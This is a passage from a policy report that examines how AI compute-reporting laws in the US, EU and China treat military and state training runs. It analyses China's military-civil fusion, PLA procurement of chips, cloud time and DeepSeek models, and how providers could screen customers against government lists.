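An army has no sales revenue, so it would not meet a revenue test however large a model it trained. California could not regulate the Pentagon in any case, because American courts have held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) that states cannot control the federal government's own operations without the consent of Congress. States can regulate federal contractors, provided they treat them no worse than other companies, and a large AI company that trains a model for the Pentagon remains subject to both laws.

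SB 53 gives such a contractor some relief. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer may also redact what it publishes to protect national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. The exception for federal contracts could become a large exemption if federal agencies wrote secrecy clauses with it in mind. Redaction is safer because an investigator can later compare the public version with the original.

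The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. The exemption therefore depends on both the institution's status and the purpose of its work. In case C, it would be unclear whether a missile-guidance project with a defence grant counts as academic research.

### The bills before Congress

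The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses definitions similar to California's. A frontier developer is an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the model must also be "made available or used" in such commerce. A contractor that sells a model to the Pentagon is plainly in commerce, but an armed force that trains a model for its own weapons has a good argument that it is not. However, it would probably buy its chips and electricity from companies that are in commerce.

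The bill's public safety framework and yearly compliance audit apply only to large frontier developers. To qualify as one, a developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. A ministry does not meet the revenue test, but a contractor can meet it with revenue from the ministry.

The spending test may still leave out a specialist contractor. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 69 million chip-hours in the earlier worked example would cost about $140 million. If compute were its only cost, a company could train seven models of that size for the Pentagon in three years and spend just under $1 billion. Spending on staff, data and failed runs would reduce the number of models it could train within that budget, but a small firm with two or three very large military models could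 easily stay below the threshold.

Like SB 53, the bill excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk. A summary from the office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026), the bill's Democratic co-lead, confirms this. The exclusion applies to a kind of risk, so the bill still covers the developer and the model. A large contractor would still need a framework for every frontier model, but the framework would not have to cover deaths from a lawful American airstrike. If someone stole the model's weights, or the developer lost control of the model, that would still be a critical safety incident. Since the clause refers only to the federal government, a company working for the British defence ministry could not use it.

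LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte's bill went to two House committees on July 23. Trahan has since revised it without him. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would put a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The comparison covers only companies and does not mention any duty on a government that trains its own model.

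The bills differ in when they would apply, which matters if a later draft extends them to the state. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so an intelligence agency that never releases its models would not need approval. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before internal use as well as before release, a requirement that suits secret models better. A contractor in case B would then have to give evaluators access to classified work, for which they would presumably need security clearances.

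The SAFE AI Act is also the easiest of the three to change. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes duties for "frontier labs", and one of the sponsors, Don Beyer, invites comments on the forthcoming text. Commenters can now ask for that text to specify whether a national laboratory is a frontier lab.

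US policymakers mostly address military AI in separate documents. A bill that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) described in June would make the Defense Department keep records of how its AI systems select targets and ban removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A military AI bill from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) would let the Secretary designate "high-consequence" uses, including cyber operations and intelligence support to lethal targeting. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 bars the national security agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

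These texts weaken the claim that an exempt military is unregulated. But the provisions described here depend on how the military uses AI, so they would not apply to a very large training run whose use nobody has yet decided, which is the kind of run that compute reporting is meant to disclose.

### Reserving military matters for the command in Chinese law

Article 54 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, directs the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to write separate measures for protecting military data on the basis of the law. The law therefore does not exempt the armed forces from data security. The Cybersecurity Law has a similar clause for military networks. It was Article 78 in the original 2017 text, but amendments in force since January 1, 2026 renumbered the later articles, so a citation should give the version.

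Both clauses depend on what is being protected, regardless of who holds it. If a PLA unit rents space from a civilian cloud company (case A), the commission's rules would govern the military data, and the civilian authorities would still supervise the company as the network's operator. A contractor's machines (case B) and a university's (case C) could fall under both the commission and the civilian authorities. The commission alone makes the rules for the PLA's own network (case D).

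The Data Security Law does not define military data, so the scope of the exemption depends largely on what the commission counts as military, and no civilian regulator can overrule it. A foreign government trying to check the commission's decisions would have even less information, especially if the measures were secret.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, or models that the PLA keeps for itself. The measures therefore don't need a military exemption, for the same reason that the EU's notification duty doesn't reach an army's private model.

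None of these Chinese texts sets a compute threshold that triggers a report. The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI that promises support for computing infrastructure and better risk monitoring, but gives no compute figure. China does not appear to have enacted a general AI law, and the model drafts that Chinese legal scholars published in 2023 and 2024 have no official standing. If China did require compute reports, its existing laws suggest that reports on military runs would go to the Central Military Commission and those on civilian runs to a civilian agency.

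### Should the state be exempt at all?

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for an exemption. A rival that obtained a report giving the number of operations, the dates and the type of chip could estimate what a program costs and when it will finish. One report of 10^26 operations implies spending of around $140 million on the assumptions above, and several years of reports would show how fast the program is growing. Government files are sometimes stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances.

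This is a good reason not to publish military reports or share them with foreign regulators, but a much weaker reason for a government not to report to its own security-cleared office. American law already provides part of the protection that confidential reporting would need. Under the Defense Production Act, the government may not publish survey answers that a company has asked it to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence.

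Defence ministries also object to civilian control over operations. They do not want a commerce official to be able to stop a training run while they prepare for a war. This objection is strong against the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, which include powers to block a model, but weak against a rule that only requires reports, since such a rule gives officials no power to stop anything.

A limit on legal competence is harder to get around, because the legislature has no power to impose the duty at all. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the "sole responsibility of each Member State". The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from the organization's work, and the Council's AI convention repeats the exclusion. An EU rule requiring the French army to report its own training runs to Brussels would probably fail in court.

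By analogy with a ruling on telecoms companies, the EU could perhaps make cloud companies report on military customers (cases A and B) while having no power over the state's own machines (case D). In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied to a British law requiring telecoms companies to pass data to the intelligence agencies, because the British law regulated what the companies did, even though its purpose was national security. Measures that a state carries out directly, without imposing a duty on a company, remain a matter for national law.

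A state's claim that its security requires an exemption is not always enough. The EU's treaties allow a member state to withhold information when "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Finland relied on this when it refused to pay customs duties on imported military equipment. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled against Finland, because a state that invokes its security must also show that the exception is necessary.

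Exempting government and defence, however, weakens the early warning that reporting is meant to provide. A model that can hack into power stations can do so whether a ministry or a start-up trained it, and a military model's weights can also be stolen. A regulator that receives only civilian reports will underestimate the country's total compute and will not know by how much.

Exemptions also give a company that wants to avoid reporting a reason to seek a small defence contract and describe its main model as military work. Exemptions based on purpose are the most vulnerable because the company itself judges whether it qualifies. The word "only" in the bank rule and the government's list in NIS2 partly guard against this. For a national rule, it is better to keep the duty to report, send military reports to a security-cleared office, and let the state withhold particular details. A full exemption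 makes sense mainly where the legislature has no power over the state's own work.

In the table, "out" means that the clause would remove the report from the regulator's view, and "in" means that the report would remain.

| Form and model text | Who decides | Who can check | Mixed use | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status: US bank rule, widened to every duty | Provider, on the customer's word | Regulator, from the provider's file | Any commercial activity ends the exemption | Out | In | In | Out |
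| Purpose: EU AI Act, widened to models | Developer | Hardly anyone | Any civilian purpose brings the model in | Out | Out | Out for purely military runs | Out |
| Defence matters: Council of Europe convention | Each state | Nobody outside the state | Unsettled | Out | Out | Out for defence work | Out |
| Exclusive site: Energy Efficiency Directive | Operator | Inspector, from the list of tenants | One civilian customer ends the exemption | Out only at a dedicated site | Out only at a dedicated site | In | Out at defence sites |
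| Named supplier: NIS2 | Government | Nobody outside the state | Only the defence part is exempt | Out if the state names the provider | Out if the state names the provider | Out for defence work, if named | Out |
| Definition: BIS proposal of September 2024 | Developer | BIS, for companies | No effect | Probably out | In | In | Probably out, unless a contractor runs the machines |
| Revenue test: SB 53 and RAISE Act, main duties | Developer | State authorities, for companies | No effect | Out | In if large enough | In if large enough | Out |
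| Military command: Chinese data and network laws | Central Military Commission | No civilian body | Split between two authorities | Split | Split | Split | Out |

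## How military-civil fusion mixes civilian and military computing in China

China's data and network laws put military matters under the Central Military Commission and leave the rest to civilian agencies. Applying that split to compute requires knowing which computers and training runs are military. Military-civil fusion makes this harder because the policy encourages the use of the same companies, laboratories and machines for both military and civilian work.

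People drafting compute reporting rules need to know, for each way the PLA can get access to civilian computing, whether the state can compel that access, whether it pays for it, and whether anyone has documented it. Two existing views of military-civil fusion are too general for this. Some American officials have described the policy as if every Chinese company already worked for the military, while some specialists see it as a long effort to fix a weak procurement system, with uneven results.

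### From Deng's arms factories to a national strategy

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian and military economies since the end of the Mao era. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration", which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao brought in the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Deng wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, while Xi Jinping also wants the PLA to draw on civilian technology and money, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025).

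Early versions of military-civil fusion achieved little. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 report by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes private companies in the 1990s and 2000s that struggled to raise capital for defence work. Senior officers kept buying from the state conglomerates they knew, sometimes because of graft, even when a private supplier may have had something better.

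Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), another Washington research institute, ranks it as perhaps the most significant of seven such strategies. It was also a main pillar of Xi's reform of the armed forces, according to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University. In 2017 Xi set up the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, a Communist Party body of top party, state and military leaders, and became its chair. Kania and Laskai read the commission's creation as a sign that leaders were frustrated with the strategy's progress.

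### The change of name

In his report to the Party Congress in October 2017, Xi promised to deepen military-civilian integration and to "build integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", according to the official English text quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration*. The use of these two phrases later diverged.

The phrase "military-civil fusion" became less common. It had appeared in the government's annual work report since 2014, but the 2020 report left it out, as Ho noted in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, writes that the authorities began censoring the term in 2019, after foreign governments had started to treat it as a threat. McFaul and colleagues, however, call the reasons for the decline unclear.

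The second phrase replaced the first. The Party communiqué on the 14th Five-Year Plan, in a translation by Janes, called for "an integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Cheung, a specialist on the Chinese defence economy at the University of California San Diego, shortens this to national strategic integration. He counted articles containing the Chinese phrase in four major outlets and on the defence ministry's website. They averaged fewer than 20 a year from 2017 to 2021, then reached 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi discussed the idea with military delegates to the national legislature that March. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* reports that Party documents from late 2025 still use similar wording.

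Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences explain "capabilities" as the ability to organize, coordinate and use strategic resources, power and means for national goals. This definition is vague. It is also broader than fusion because it covers the coordination of whole national strategies as well as dealings between companies and the army. Cheung identifies six priorities in Xi's March 2023 remarks, including building up strategic reserves and infrastructure, and joint innovation on strategic projects, with a role for national laboratories in fields that include AI. None of the six specifically mentions data centers in Cheung's summary.

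There is good evidence that military-civil fusion continues under a newer name, national strategic integration. He Kun, a fusion specialist at the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in May 2023 that the commission Xi created in 2017 designs and supervises the new system. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a *Diplomat* article reposted by QOSHE, starts from the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 and argues that Beijing stopped talking about the strategy without giving it up. But *Back to the Future* (Cheung 2025) calls national strategic integration opaque and in its infancy, so nobody outside the leadership can say with confidence how much it has added.

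Companies have changed their wording too. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found at least 18 listed companies that had obscured the name of one of their investors, the National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund, by deleting the characters for "military-civil fusion" from recent shareholder reports or replacing them with asterisks. A cloud provider that searched customers' filings for the phrase would have missed all 18. American law still uses the phrase, for example in the definition behind the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But a drafter would do better to describe the relevant conduct, since China has mostly stopped using the label.

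### Contracts with private companies

The best-documented channel is ordinary procurement. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a keyword search and a language model to identify the notices, and a human reader reviewed cases where the two disagreed. The "AI-related" category is broad and includes drones, simulators and data-processing systems as well as language models.

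The notices name 1,560 winning organizations. Researchers examined the 338 that won at least two contracts, after crediting subsidiaries' wins to their parent companies, and sorted them into three groups. A "nontraditional vendor" is a company that reports no state ownership.

| Repeat winners | Organizations | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
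| Universities and research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

(The 40 is what remains after subtracting the other two groups from 338. The 410 is an estimate from the state firms' total value, their average contract and the 21% of their notices that gave no price.)

Private vendors make up 72% of the repeat winners and won nearly half of this group's contracts, but they received only about a quarter of the disclosed money. The 40 state firms received 63%. A *Diplomat* article on QOSHE cites the same study to argue that private firms do most of the delivering in military AI. That is fair if delivering means winning contracts, but the larger contracts went to the state conglomerates. The study excludes the 1,222 organizations that won a single contract, so the 72% figure describes regular suppliers, not everyone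 who sold to the PLA.

Public contract notices probably overstate private companies' share of China's military AI work, although no one outside the PLA can say by how much. The notices leave out classified contracts. The PLA also has most reason to advertise openly when it wants bids from companies it does not already know, and it can give work to established, security-cleared suppliers without advertising.

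Private companies take part mainly for commercial gain. McFaul and colleagues list subsidies, a better reputation, and access to later contracts that the PLA awards by invitation, often with higher margins than civilian sales. But much defence work requires licences and secrecy clearances, and Kania and Laskai report that these legal requirements deter many companies.

"Private" is also a loose term. iFlytek Digital, the top nontraditional vendor with 20 contracts, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden also counts as nontraditional, although a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016 and two regional governments invested heavily in it. It has sold a complete combat drone to the PLA Rocket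 Force. A check of beneficial owners might identify the executives or the regional governments, but it would miss the Rocket Force, which is a customer.

Very little of this spending could have paid for a large training run. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the average private vendor's contract would buy 85,000 chip-hours, about one eight-hundredth of what the earlier example needs for 10^26 operations. The disclosed contracts total $535.5 million over two years. If the PLA had spent all of it on renting chips, it could have paid for just under four such runs, but much of the money clearly went to drones and software.

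Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied the earlier stage, when the PLA asks for bids, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Most of the requests they examined had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. They take this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. A few projects to map and predict ocean conditions also asked for data storage and computing resources.

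A request shows only what a military unit wanted. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether anyone built a working system or whether the PLA adopted it. Other researchers cannot easily check their reading of the requests, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents.

### Universities and shared laboratories

Chinese universities have documented links to the PLA, and for some of them those links are close to their purpose. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large state research organization, won 92 of the contracts in the CSET award data. The "Seven Sons of National Defense", public universities that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees, won another 114.

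Ordinary civilian universities are the harder case. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, one of them for software that generates virtual targets for testing drones. East China Normal University, originally a teacher-training college, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, rates Chinese universities by how closely they work with the military. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, 29 were rated "high" or "very high", 14 were rated "medium" or "low", and eight were not in the institute's tracker. A provider that relied on the ratings would have paid little attention to 22 of the 51. Part of the reason is that the tracker dates from 2019 and the contracts from 2023 and 2024.

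Shared laboratories connect companies to the military. Kania and Laskai give the example of an AI fusion center in Tianjin that works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science and partners with SubBlue, which makes underwater robots for defence and commercial customers.

None of these sources shows which computers did the work. Tsinghua could have written its virtual-target software on a professor's workstation, a campus cluster shared with biologists, or rented cloud servers. The contracts show that civilian universities do military research, and some of it probably runs on shared machines, but no one has published usage records that would show how much.

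### Supercomputing centers and rented chips

China's national supercomputing centers are the clearest example of computers with both civilian and military users, though most of the public evidence comes from American accusations. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, and to the national centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. It said it believed the university's Tianhe supercomputers at these centers were being used for nuclear-weapons work. In 2021 it extended the restrictions to the centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, saying they supported military modernization or weapons programs. The centers also serve universities, weather forecasters and companies. Commerce published no usage logs, so the balance between military and civilian work is unknown.

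These supercomputing centers are better evidence of civilian-military sharing than of large AI training. Tianhe-2 was the world's fastest supercomputer when it launched in 2013, with a peak of about 5.5 × 10^16 operations a second. About 55 H100 chips reach the same peak in the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. A center would need thousands of newer chips to host a training run of reportable size in a reasonable time.

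*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a PLA request from July 2024 to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster. The supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips, which are American designs. This is case A, an armed force renting compute, although the published request does not show whether anyone supplied the hours.

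The PLA unit's request for 10 million core-hours could amount to only 18 servers running for a year, since core-hours normally count the cores of ordinary processors and a server often has 64 of them. Even if the PLA unit had meant 10 million hours on A100 chips, a very generous reading, the chips would perform about 4.5 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilization, less than half the European reporting threshold.

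McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA more often asked to buy chips outright. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. At the speed assumed in the earlier worked example, sixteen H100s would take about 50 years to reach 10^25 operations. They could still be very useful for running finished models or training small ones. McFaul and Bresnick have seen hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware but say they can't estimate the overall scale from the documents.

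WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The report describes a framework contract for chip time, worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded to Paratera, a listed company that pools and resells computing capacity. The hardware stays in a commercial data center, and the military sends its jobs there. At $2 per chip-hour, the contract would cover 1.4 million chip-hours, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^24 operations.

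This contract matters more for a reporting rule than its size suggests. WireScreen is concerned that customs officers have no shipment to stop, because no chip crosses a border. A duty to report customers would work much better, since Paratera has the contract and billing records. But Paratera is a Chinese company in China, so only a Chinese rule, or a shared standard that China applied, would make it report.

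The largest contract WireScreen found, at about $55 million, was for a 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. If that cluster trains models for the PLA, it falls under case D, because the military owns the machines.

WireScreen's records do not fully support its headline. An award shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* explains that the records do not indicate whether the restricted chips ever arrived. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said that China has plenty of its own chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the PLA could want American chips, as the records clearly show it does, without depending on them.

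### Civilian models in military systems

The PLA can also benefit from civilian compute without renting chips, by using a model that a civilian company has already trained. DeepSeek, a private Chinese AI company, publishes the weights of its main models for anyone to download. A military unit can run these models on its own servers without DeepSeek's knowledge.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private hardware maker with clearance for classified projects, whose machines run mainly on Huawei chips. The sample is tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement platform posts every day.

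Reuters separately reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). A longer version of the story in BusinessWorld adds that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. DeepSeek was the popular choice in both counts for 2025, but they do not show how widely the PLA used it.

McFaul and Bresnick describe one tender for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and another for a training range where DeepSeek would help with hacking exercises. However, Jamestown cites PLA researchers at an army artillery academy who found that DeepSeek's compact V3 model sometimes produced unstable or over-aggressive tactical suggestions, such as assigning too many targets.

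A rule on training runs would not have recorded this military use, and it might not have recorded the model either. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the basis of its better-known R1, gives 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used for each piece of text) and 14.8 trillion pieces of training text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per piece, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

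The PLA uses civilian models, and McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models. If they are right, a rule that exempted every Chinese military training run could still capture the training behind many military systems, provided the civilian labs had to report and the threshold was low enough. But fusion also gives the labs many military contracts they could cite to pass off their main models as defence work.

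The procurement notices may name a model's developer, such as DeepSeek, but they don't identify the data center where the developer trained the model or the chips it used. They also usually don't show whether the contractor retrained the model on military data, which would be a separate and probably small training run.

### Legal duties to assist and to mobilize

Contracts and downloads are voluntary, but China also has laws that could force a compute provider to help. These laws support the most alarming accounts of military-civil fusion.

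Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies, which under the law include the military's intelligence arms, request the help they need. The National Security Law of 2015 also requires organizations to give the security agencies and the relevant military bodies necessary support and assistance.

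Defence mobilization is the stronger power, but the state can use it only after the national legislature's standing committee has decided on mobilization. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 then allows the state to requisition civilian equipment, facilities and sites. Owners must comply, and the state must return what it takes or pay compensation. The law does not mention AI chips, but its general wording easily covers a data center.

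Chinese leaders have paid more attention to mobilization in recent years. The original fusion strategy was vague about it, but the Party's recommendations for the last Five-Year Plan gave it new emphasis (Defense One 2021). Cheung also regards wartime preparation as central to national strategic integration, with the armed forces able to draw on civilian transport and communications. Large data centers would be an obvious addition to those resources.

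These are real legal powers, but they differ from a duty to take part in fusion. Kania and Laskai list that supposed duty as a myth. They accept that the party-state can make a company hand over technology without a law, but argue that in practice the policy uses incentives more than coercion, because an order cannot make companies keep inventing things for the army. No public case appears to show an agency using either law to take over a commercial cluster for AI training.

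A state power can affect a reporting rule even if the state has never visibly used it. A Chinese company may be an ordinary civilian customer when it opens an account and receive a request from military intelligence a year later, a change that an identity check at sign-up would miss. Asking the customer on whose behalf it is training, the remedy suggested earlier for hidden contractors, may also fail because the intelligence law could forbid a truthful answer. Chinese officials reply to such concerns by pointing to Article 8 of the same law, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of organizations.

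The distinction between civilian and military computing would matter less in wartime, because a government that has started requisitioning data centers is unlikely to keep sending foreign powers accurate reports on what it trains there.

### How well the policy works

American alarm about military-civil fusion peaked around 2020, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned technology companies about it and President Trump restricted visas for Chinese graduate students with links to fusion. More recent accounts keep some of the concern. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025), a paper for the US Marine Corps University Press, describes a whole-of-society effort that has sped up the PLA's modernization. In testimony to a congressional commission, Kania (2023) called fusion a grand strategy to link economic development and military modernization.

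In 2021, Kania and Laskai called the "fusion" in military-civil fusion primarily aspirational. More than 35 investment funds had announced over $68.5 billion for fusion companies, but some apparently had not spent the money they raised, and others may have overstated their funds. State arms makers still had their monopolies, and only a small proportion of private companies had worked on defence projects.

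Procurement data from 2023 and 2024 support parts of both views. In the CSET award notices, 3,789 organizations made at least one bid. China has more than 400,000 companies with official high-tech status, so even if every bidder were one of them, less than 1% of those companies took part. That supports Kania and Laskai's point that most Chinese technology companies do not openly work for the army. Secret work would raise the share, but it would have to be extremely widespread to change the conclusion.

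However, private companies no longer appear to be shut out of small contracts. They won 61% of the contracts they bid for, almost the same as state firms at 63%. The comparison is limited because the notices list only the three most competitive bids, so a company that regularly came fifth would not be counted as losing. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say only that the figures cast doubt on the idea that state firms face little competition.

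It is also hard to say how much of the change comes from the policy, and McFaul and colleagues do not claim to know. Of the 243 private vendors, 73 started between 2015 and 2017, while Xi was promoting fusion. But China's technology industry was also booming in those years, so some of these companies might have sold to the army anyway.

Fusion appears to have widened the lower end of the PLA's market while leaving the conglomerates in charge of major weapons. Even that limited success complicates compute reporting. If a Chinese rule exempted military users by ownership, it would exempt the 40 state firms among the PLA's regular AI suppliers but not the 243 private ones. If it exempted everyone with a PLA contract, Tsinghua's weather and medical models might go unreported along with its drone software.

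### Different in kind from American contracting?

Chinese officials present military-civil fusion as normal state-building. Xi told the 2017 Party Congress that making the country prosperous and its armed forces strong should go together. Officials have called American criticism hypocritical, and Chinese scholars also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system. According to Kania and Laskai, many Chinese experts consider the United States the most "fused" country in the world.

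The United States also links civilian and military technology. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded early work on the internet, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit exists to buy from commercial technology companies. China has copied some of this. Its Central Military Commission set up a rapid-response group in Shenzhen, a center of the technology industry, with a job much like the Defense Innovation Unit's. *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, an article in the American strategy journal *The Strategy Bridge*, makes a similar comparison but stresses that the two approaches also differ.

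Both governments can also compel companies. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of their other customers. But American companies can sometimes resist. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after its employees protested, and it stayed in business. A Chinese company would have much less chance of winning such a case or refusing so publicly. Kania and Laskai similarly name the rule of law and public accountability as the parts of the American model that China's current system cannot copy.

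Chinese and American military contracts differ mainly in degree, but the difference in a company's ability to refuse is closer to one of kind. That gives the United States good reason to be more suspicious of a Chinese customer's assurances than of a British one's, but less reason to write separate definitions. An American contractor on a classified project also could not tell a foreign cloud company whom it was working for, and a large American AI company sells to both the Pentagon and the public, much as iFlytek and its former subsidiary do in China. A definition that covers training for any armed force, whoever owns the contractor, would apply to both countries without mentioning fusion.

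## Deciding whether a customer is a military or state user

Under a reporting rule, the compute provider usually has to apply the definition of military training to its customers. It can borrow five tests from American export controls: look for the customer's name on a government list, trace its owners, find out where its parent company is headquartered, ask what the computing is for, or watch how the customer uses the machines. Officials designed most of these tests to decide who may receive American chips, and some of the tests work badly for deciding who must report a training run.

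### What the provider would do

When a customer wants enough chips for a large training run, a careful provider could work through these steps:

1. Collect the customer's registered name in its original script, its address, and the name of anyone else the work is for.
2. Search for all of those names on the government lists.
3. Trace the owners up to the top company, adding up their shares, and record where that company has its headquarters.
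4. Ask for a signed statement of what the model is for and who will receive it.
5. Compare the statement with the size and timing of the customer's computing, and with public records such as contract notices.
6. Repeat the checks when the owners change or the usage stops fitting the statement.

The form should let the provider answer "unclear" as well as "military", "state" or "civilian". If it offers only yes and no, a provider with little evidence will tend to write "no", because it may lose the customer by answering "yes". The regulator should also receive the result of each test separately, because a single ticked box would not distinguish a state-owned company with no known military work from a private company with a PLA contract, which raises different questions.

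### Named lists

Checking a customer against a government list is the easiest test because the government has already done the investigating. The provider needs little more than the customer's accurate name and address.

BIS's Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive some or all of the American goods, software and technology that export rules cover. The legal standard for listing a party is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved in activities against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

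The Entity List covers much more than military work. BIS added iFlytek in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, for example. A provider that treated every listed entity as a military customer would therefore misclassify some of them.

Until recently, a company on the list could also rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

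The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies under section 1260H of the defence authorization act for 2021. It covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States and that either belong to the PLA, act for it, or count as "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. The grounds for being a contributor include:

- affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
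- a location in a military-civil fusion zone
- a military production licence
- advertising on a Chinese military procurement platform

The list grew from 134 names in January 2025 to 188 in June 2026, including Alibaba and Baidu. It is still short compared with the 3,789 organizations in the CSET data that bid for the PLA's AI contracts, though many probably do no business in the United States.

Legally, the Pentagon's list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing. Since June 30, 2026, the department may not sign contracts with listed companies, and a year later it must also stop buying their products through other suppliers. Being listed does not cut off a company's access to American chips or cloud services, but banks and business partners may avoid the company, which partly explains why companies contest their listing.

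In February 2026, the Pentagon posted a version of its list of Chinese military companies that named Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it. Alibaba denied being a military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy and threatened legal action. Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company baseless. The Chinese government has long described such lists as discriminatory.

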